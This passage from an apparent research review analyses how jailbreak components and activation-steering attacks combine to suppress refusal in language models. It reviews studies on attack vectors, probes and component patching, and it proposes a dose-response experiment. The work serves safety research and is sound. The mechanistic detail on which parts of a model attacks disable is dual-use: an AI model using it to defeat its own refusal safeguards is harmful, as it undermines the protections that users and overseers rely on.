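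Parts B and C have almost the same effect on refusal when used alone, leaving 64.0% and 64.6%. If refusal depended on a single scale, whatever its shape, they should also have almost the same effect when combined with A. But A with B leaves 23.6% refusal, while A with C leaves 40.3%. A layered model could explain the gap if A and C weaken some of the same safeguards and A and B weaken different ones.

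Refusal is hard to score, which weakens that evidence. The two pairs produced almost the same compliance. The gap in refusals comes from answers counted as neither compliance nor refusal, which made up 25.8% of answers for A with B and 8.8% for A with C. If many of those answers were deflections, they should count as refusals, and most of the gap would disappear. The figures are also averages, so B and C might affect different requests or different models.

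Parts of one framing can also complete one another, the opposite of the interference that may have affected Bugnot and colleagues' pairs. For example, an instruction that refers to a scenario may mean little without the scenario. The excess could then come from how a model interprets the text and be weak evidence about how refusal mechanisms combine. In an extended analysis of four models, the worst-case allowance for labelling errors was also wide enough that there may have been no interaction between B and C.

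### Whether different attacks act on the same variable

If attacks all lower the same internal variable, their effects should be partly interchangeable, but if they disable different safeguards, a defence against one attack might not stop another. Researchers have looked for a common variable by comparing activations under different attacks.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) calculated a vector for each type of attack by averaging the change it produced in a model's activations. In four models from 2023 and 2024, the vectors' cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model answered prompts on which attacks of many types had succeeded. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector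 of the same length lowered it to between 57% and 71%.

The vectors therefore share something that affects refusal, but the attacks may still work differently. If they disable different detectors that feed the same refusal direction, subtracting either attack's vector could still restore refusal. Ball and colleagues also found that effective attacks usually weakened the harmfulness signal, but how much they weakened it did not clearly predict how well they worked.

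*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that, across seven attack methods and five models, successful prompts suppressed components that promote refusal words and amplified components that promote agreement. Some similarity of this kind is almost unavoidable, since an attack that produces a compliant answer must make refusal words less likely and agreement more likely. The pattern is therefore better evidence that the attacks produce similar outputs than that they have the same underlying cause.

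Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion, inferring that different attacks exploit distinct features. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed, using 10,800 attempts that covered 35 methods. On attack types included in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models and over 80% accurate in three. On types left out of training, average accuracy was usually below 70% and often below chance, though the probes transferred consistently better in a Mistral model.

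Below-chance accuracy suggests that the probes may have learned to recognise types of attack. If an unfamiliar attack used an unrelated mechanism, a probe should do no better than guessing, but there is no obvious reason for it to do worse. If one type of attack in the training data succeeds 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a probe can predict success with 90% accuracy just by telling them apart. That probe will be wrong most of the time on a new type that resembles the first but rarely succeeds. Poor transfer therefore shows that these probes relied on cues specific to some attacks, but the model could still have a common refusal variable that the probes didn't use.

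*NeuroBreak* (2025) falls between these positions. In its case study, an expert used a visual tool to compare attacks and concluded that some families of attacks share a pathway, while rewritten instructions follow a different one. Because this comes from a case study, it is more useful as a hypothesis than as an estimate of how many pathways exist.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 attack strategies on 20 models and found that an attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. This suggests that attacks exploit features that models share. But transfer can't show whether different attacks act on the same variable within a model, because similar models could share one safeguard or several separate ones.

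Chowdhury and colleagues give more direct evidence from interventions in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the outputs of selected components with outputs from a run that lacked one part of the framing. For part B, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in one layer reduced harmful compliance the most, by 56.2 points. For part C, replacing the output of a feed-forward network five layers earlier reduced it the most, by 33.3 points. The two parts evidently had their greatest influence at different places in the model.

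The attacks' effects seem to come together later. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how strongly the model internally distinguished harmful from harmless requests, with and without the framing. On one set of requests, when the framing succeeded, this difference kept 75% to 80% of its strength at the request itself but only 9% to 14% at the tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26% to 30% at those later tokens. Some of the drop between positions is expected, because the later tokens come after all of the framing and so can be affected more by it. The gap between successful and failed attacks is more informative, because both measurements come from the same position.

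Editing the activations at that later position restored refusal but also affected harmless requests. An edit that reversed part B's average effect raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Different parts of an attack can therefore act through different components and still affect a common tendency to refuse. This is consistent with both the single-scale and layered models. The difference between them is whether any separate decision to refuse remains when that common tendency falls.

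### Predictions against results

The table scores each model against the combinations measured so far, including two from earlier experiments. "Possible" means a model is consistent with a result but did not predict it.

| Combination | Switch | Single scale | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Llama-2's refusal direction while a safety prompt is present | Poor | Good | Good |
| Steering a reasoning model's answer and changing its reasoning | Poor, narrowly | Good | Good |
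| Steering with examples, on personality questions | Poor | Good | Possible |
| Examples with a competing-objectives prompt | Possible | Good | Possible |
| Examples with an adversarial suffix | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 132 pairs of prompt changes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Three parts of a role-play framing | Poor | Possible | Possible |

The switch model does worst because combined effects repeatedly exceed the maximum it allows. The comparison between the other two models is much less even-handed than the table suggests, because neither has yet had to make a prediction about refusal that could easily have been wrong. The single-scale model can be made to fit better by choosing the scale, and the layered model by choosing how many safeguards there are and which attacks affect them.

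### The missing measurement

No study found so far fits the rival combination rules to the same refusal data. Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of parts, but each part was either present or absent, with no varying doses. Bigelow and colleagues varied two doses but did not measure refusal.

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) offers a statistical template from a neighbouring subject, the effect of manipulative prompts on factual accuracy and deference. It fits a logistic regression, with separate terms for each factor and for interactions between factors. For two pressures on refusal, *x* and *y*, the equivalent would be

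log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*y* + β₁₂*xy*

If the pressures add in log-odds, the interaction term β₁₂ is 0. A nonzero value could just mean that they add on a different scale. To check this, researchers would need to fit each rival rule to the effects of single pressures and compare its predictions with the results for combinations left out of the fit.

Steering strength and number of examples would suit this test because both can be varied by degree and steering can't remove the examples from the prompt. Five levels of each would give 25 combinations, so testing 200 requests would take 5,000 runs of an open-weight model. An experimenter could measure the log-odds of opening with a refusal in each run, then sample full answers to check that the opening words match what the model goes on to do. Harmless requests at the same levels would show whether steering and examples also change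 over-refusal, and harmless examples would control for prompt length.

The results should be kept separate for each request, because the three models then predict different patterns. In their simplest forms, they predict that a model will answer a given request under these conditions:

| Model of refusal | Condition for an answer |
|---|---|
| Switch | Either pressure is strong enough by itself |
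| Single scale | The two pushes add up to enough |
| Two safeguards, each affected by a different pressure | Both pressures are strong enough |

On a chart of steering strength against number of examples, the three models would give different boundaries between refusal and compliance. With a single scale, the boundary would slope, because more of one pressure could make up for less of the other. With each of the other two models, it would have a right-angled corner, and the two corners would face opposite ways. Random word choice would blur all three boundaries. But under the two-safeguard model, if only one pressure increased, compliance would level off at the other safeguard's failure rate once the safeguard against that pressure had failed.
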